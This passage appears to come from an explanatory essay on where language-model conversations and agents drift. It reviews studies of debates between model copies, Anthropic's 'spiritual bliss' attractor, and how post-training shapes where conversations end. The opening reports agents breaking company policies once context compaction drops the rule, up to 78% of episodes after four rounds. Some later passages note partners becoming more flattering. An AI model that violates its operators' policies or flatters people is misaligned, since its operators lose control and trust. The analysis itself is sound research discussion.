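Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it. GLM broke company policies in 7% of episodes when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Its good record after compaction therefore depended on what its summaries preserved, not on a stronger tendency to obey. Keeping the rule in a system message that compaction left untouched prevented the increase in violations. Losing the rule in a summary is the same kind of failure as when software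 stopped sending the agent Paul's persona, except that here a model left the information out.

In both studies, agents that lose a rule move toward what they do without one. But most of these tests involve a single compaction and measure one forbidden action at a time. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds, which is consistent with more information being lost each round. That doesn't show that the rest of the agent's behavior approached its default. A fuller test would start agents with opposite instructions, compact their histories many times, and check whether both end up behaving like an agent that had no instruction and went through the same number of compactions.

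## What happens when models converse with each other

Two copies of one model share a prior because they have the same weights, and when they talk to each other, no human adds new material. This makes their conversation closer to the theory of chains than an ordinary chat is. But the software usually sends each copy the whole conversation, so the copies resemble the coin flipper that rereads its own predictions and settles at a different value in each run. If conversations between copies keep ending in the same place, something other than ideal rereading is probably the cause.

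The comparison isn't exact, because each copy receives its own messages in the assistant's role and its partner's in the user's role. Post-training teaches a model to help whoever is in the user's role. Here the user is another copy of the model, which has no request of its own and keeps offering to help in return.

### Where debates between copies end

Ko and Geiping started each debate with a neutral message about one of 20 topics, such as zoos or free college. The system prompt told one copy of the model that it believed in one side and the other copy that it believed in the opposite. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Without the subtraction, a reply about zoos would be far from a reply about taxes even if the same model wrote both. The remaining differences mostly reflect how a model writes and argues.

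They then compared where different models ended. Let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s final replies from their center, $\mu_A$. The basin separation score takes the average squared distance between $A$'s final replies and those of the nearest other model, $B$, and divides it by $W(A)$. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score expands to

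$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B)}{W(A)} + \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W(A)}$$

so it can't fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of final replies would both score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. Even for Gemini, the distance between centers contributes only about 1.1 of the 4.08. Most of the rest arises because Gemini's final replies are much more alike than those of its nearest neighbor, GPT-4o mini.

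The distance between centers is better evidence. If only chance separated two models, the squared distance between their centers over 20 topics would be about $(W(A)+W(B))/20$. Calculated from the published figures, the squared distance between every model and its nearest neighbor is at least five times what chance would produce. So the models end in different regions on average, but the regions overlap a lot.

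If these regions are attractors, debates on different topics should also become more alike as they go on. The spread across topics shrank by 40% for Gemini, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5, but it grew for the other five models. This comparison probably started from the opening message, because six models had exactly the same spread at turn 1. Some of the differences between models may therefore have been present in their first replies, although their average paths kept separating after that.

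The pattern also appeared when both copies were neutral discussants, so the opposing roles didn't cause it. The neutral discussants also provide a baseline for stances, since a debater that reverts should drift from its assigned side toward the stance it takes without one. After each turn, the models rated their agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. As neutral discussants, they settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 more supportive and Claude Haiku 4.5 below the midpoint. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften in both roles, while Grok remained strongly supportive. The softening could be reversion or a compromise with the other debater.

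Only some of the changes in the debates' tone point toward the default. Agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, which resembles an agreeable assistant. But hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the arguments relied less on logic and evidence, which doesn't sound much like the cautious default.

### Which models pull and which yield

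To measure influence, Ko and Geiping compared a model's final reply to another model with the final replies both models gave to their own copies. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be where $A$ and $B$ end with their own copies, and $m_A$ where $A$ ends with $B$. The pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

The pull is 0 if $A$ hasn't moved toward $B$'s usual end point and 1 if it has moved the full distance in that direction. The table gives each model's average pull and the spread $W$ of its final replies when it debated a copy of itself.

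| Model | Pull toward partner | Spread with own copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Some of this pull would appear even if the partner had no influence. Suppose $A$'s end point on a topic varies from run to run with variance $\sigma_A^2$, $B$'s varies with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and their centers are a distance $d$ apart. If $m_A$ is just another random end point from $A$'s usual range, the measured pull will still be roughly

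$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{d^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

A model that varies a lot can look easy to influence, because an unusual $s_A$ tends to be further from $B$ and a fresh run tends to land back near $A$'s center. Two equally variable models with the same center would each show a pull of 0.5 even if neither influenced the other. Replacing $m_A$ with a second run of $A$ talking to its own copy would show how much of the pull comes from $B$'s influence.

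The results for Haiku and Gemini probably hold despite this problem. Haiku had the lowest pull, even though its end points were fairly spread out, which should have raised it. Gemini's end points were the most tightly clustered, yet it moved more than half the distance. I'm less sure about GPT-4.1 nano, because its end points were widely spread and its only partner in these results was GPT-4o mini.

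A model's dominance over its partner is how strongly it pulls the partner minus how strongly the partner pulls it. Haiku's dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini and 0.26 over Grok. Its 0.04 over Qwen could easily be chance. On average, the final replies of two different models were 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. The two GPT models' replies were 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini's replies to each other were no closer.

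Models also influenced what their partners wrote. Another model scored the replies for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku's replies stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.12 for Qwen. Haiku's partners made more of these comments than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen became more flattering instead.

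This looks a little like the mixed chain of coin flippers, in which learners with firm expectations moved the others further than they themselves moved. For a model that yields, the partner is a source of outside data, so where the model ends up depends as much on the partner as on its own prior.

### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known example comes from conversations with no assigned topic. In tests reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages.

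Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, 54 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it emerged without intentional training.

In automated safety tests, which gave Claude a task or role, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a darknet network and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

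The copies of Claude didn't seem to be seeking out spiritual content, so a preference for it may not explain these conversations. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual content appeared. Claude described the transcripts as positive when Anthropic showed them to it, but a model can describe a conversation that way without having steered toward it.

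The pattern has disappeared from later Claude models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar test with 200 conversations per model. Strings of cosmic affirmations and symbols appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Some newer models instead ended up exchanging single emoji, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 66% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 57%. In 55% of its conversations, Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent but kept discussing why it couldn't stop.

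Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly discussed the conversation itself in half of its conversations. Ko and Geiping found the same habit in its debates. The two tests used different prompts and scoring methods, so the habit probably comes from the model rather than from either test.

### Whether these end points reflect a prior

If each model has its own prior, we'd expect end points like these, which differ between models and recur across topics. But Claude Opus 4, like the models in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, left its default behavior even though it had no assigned persona to lose. It doesn't normally answer a greeting with pages of spirals, and nobody had asked it for anything unusual.

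Another possibility is that long conversations gradually undo the effects of post-training and leave a model behaving like a base model. A 2026 forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, raises this possibility and explores it by comparing versions of the open model OLMo 3 from different stages of post-training, with five conversations for each version. Copies of a version trained only on example answers repeated empty courtesies about being there to assist. After preference training, they wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. A separate reasoning version discussed physics early in reinforcement learning, but by step 2,300 four out of five conversations ended in meditative phrases.

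With five conversations per version, the details may be due to chance, but where the conversations end up evidently depends on post-training as well as pretraining. Base models often repeat themselves, so the early loops may come partly from pretraining, although the repeated words are ones an assistant would use. Running the same test on the base model would show whether the finished model moves toward the base model's behavior.

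In another example from the post, two copies of GPT-5.2 were asked to talk about climbing. Each asked for the other's level and goals and offered to tailor its advice, though neither climbs. They then refined a sentence about how climbing gyms grade their routes, and ended up sending shortened versions of it back and forth. Ordinary assistant habits seem to have caused this. Assistants normally offer to tailor or improve an answer, and a human ends the exchange once they have what they need, but a copy makes the same offer again.

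Instructions in the system prompt only partly prevented this. In one conversation, the system prompt prohibited two copies of GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks or decision trees, among other things. They began with a natural discussion of busy but unsatisfying days. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to choose from lists of words and using the answers to select a ten-minute task. When the same rules came with a request to talk about climbing, the copies stayed on the subject in all three runs.

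Conversations may stay more varied when a model talks to a different model instead of a copy of itself. In a comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader compressed the transcript files, since repetitive text compresses more. Files of conversations between different models shrank by a factor of three to four, compared with about 10 to 15 for the same models talking to their own copies. This comparison is rough because the files may contain different numbers of conversations, which would also affect compression.

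### Small tendencies that build up

The main alternative to a return to a prior is that the conversation amplifies a small bias. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Claude may have a slight lean toward spiritual topics that is barely noticeable in one reply. When two copies talk, each builds on the other's messages, and the lean accumulates.

Suppose we score messages from 0 to 10 for spiritual content. Each reply keeps a share $g$ of the previous message's score and adds a small lean $\ell$ of its own:

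$$x_{t+1} = \ell + g\,x_t, \qquad x^* = \frac{\ell}{1-g}$$

With $\ell = 0.5$ and $g = 0.9$, the reply to a plain opening scores 0.5, but the score approaches 5 as the conversation continues. If later training lowers $g$ to 0.7, the end point falls to 1.7, while the first reply still scores 0.5. So an end point could disappear between generations of Claude without visibly changing how the model answers a greeting.

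A chain of learners who choose the most probable hypothesis can also exaggerate a mild preference, but amplification can happen without losing the history or involving a second copy of the model. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview with a user who only repeated "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model usually began a story or some other entertainment and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. One story had eleven animals on a quest against a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user had added almost nothing, so the model was mostly building on its own earlier replies.

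The stances of Ko and Geiping's neutral discussants leveled off instead of becoming more and more extreme. This is evidence against runaway amplification, but not against the limited amplification in the formula, which also levels off.

Starting conversations from different places can't distinguish amplification from reversion, since both can lead to a single end point. A better test would measure how the model answers one message in a fresh chat. With the numbers above, a message halfway to the end point scores 2.5. The reply would score 2.3 if the model reverts a tenth of the way to its default of 0.5, and 2.75 if it amplifies. Because the difference is small, the test would need many replies to messages at several levels. If replies score higher than the messages all the way from the default to the end point, amplification can explain the bliss without any hidden prior for it.

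The model might also have learned that open-ended conversations between AIs turn mystical, in which case its behavior would depend on how long the conversation seems to have lasted. One could test this by sending the same message at turn 2 and at turn 25, after bland exchanges in both cases. The replies should be similar if the model is amplifying the latest message, but the reply at turn 25 should be more mystical if the model has learned to expect that of long conversations.
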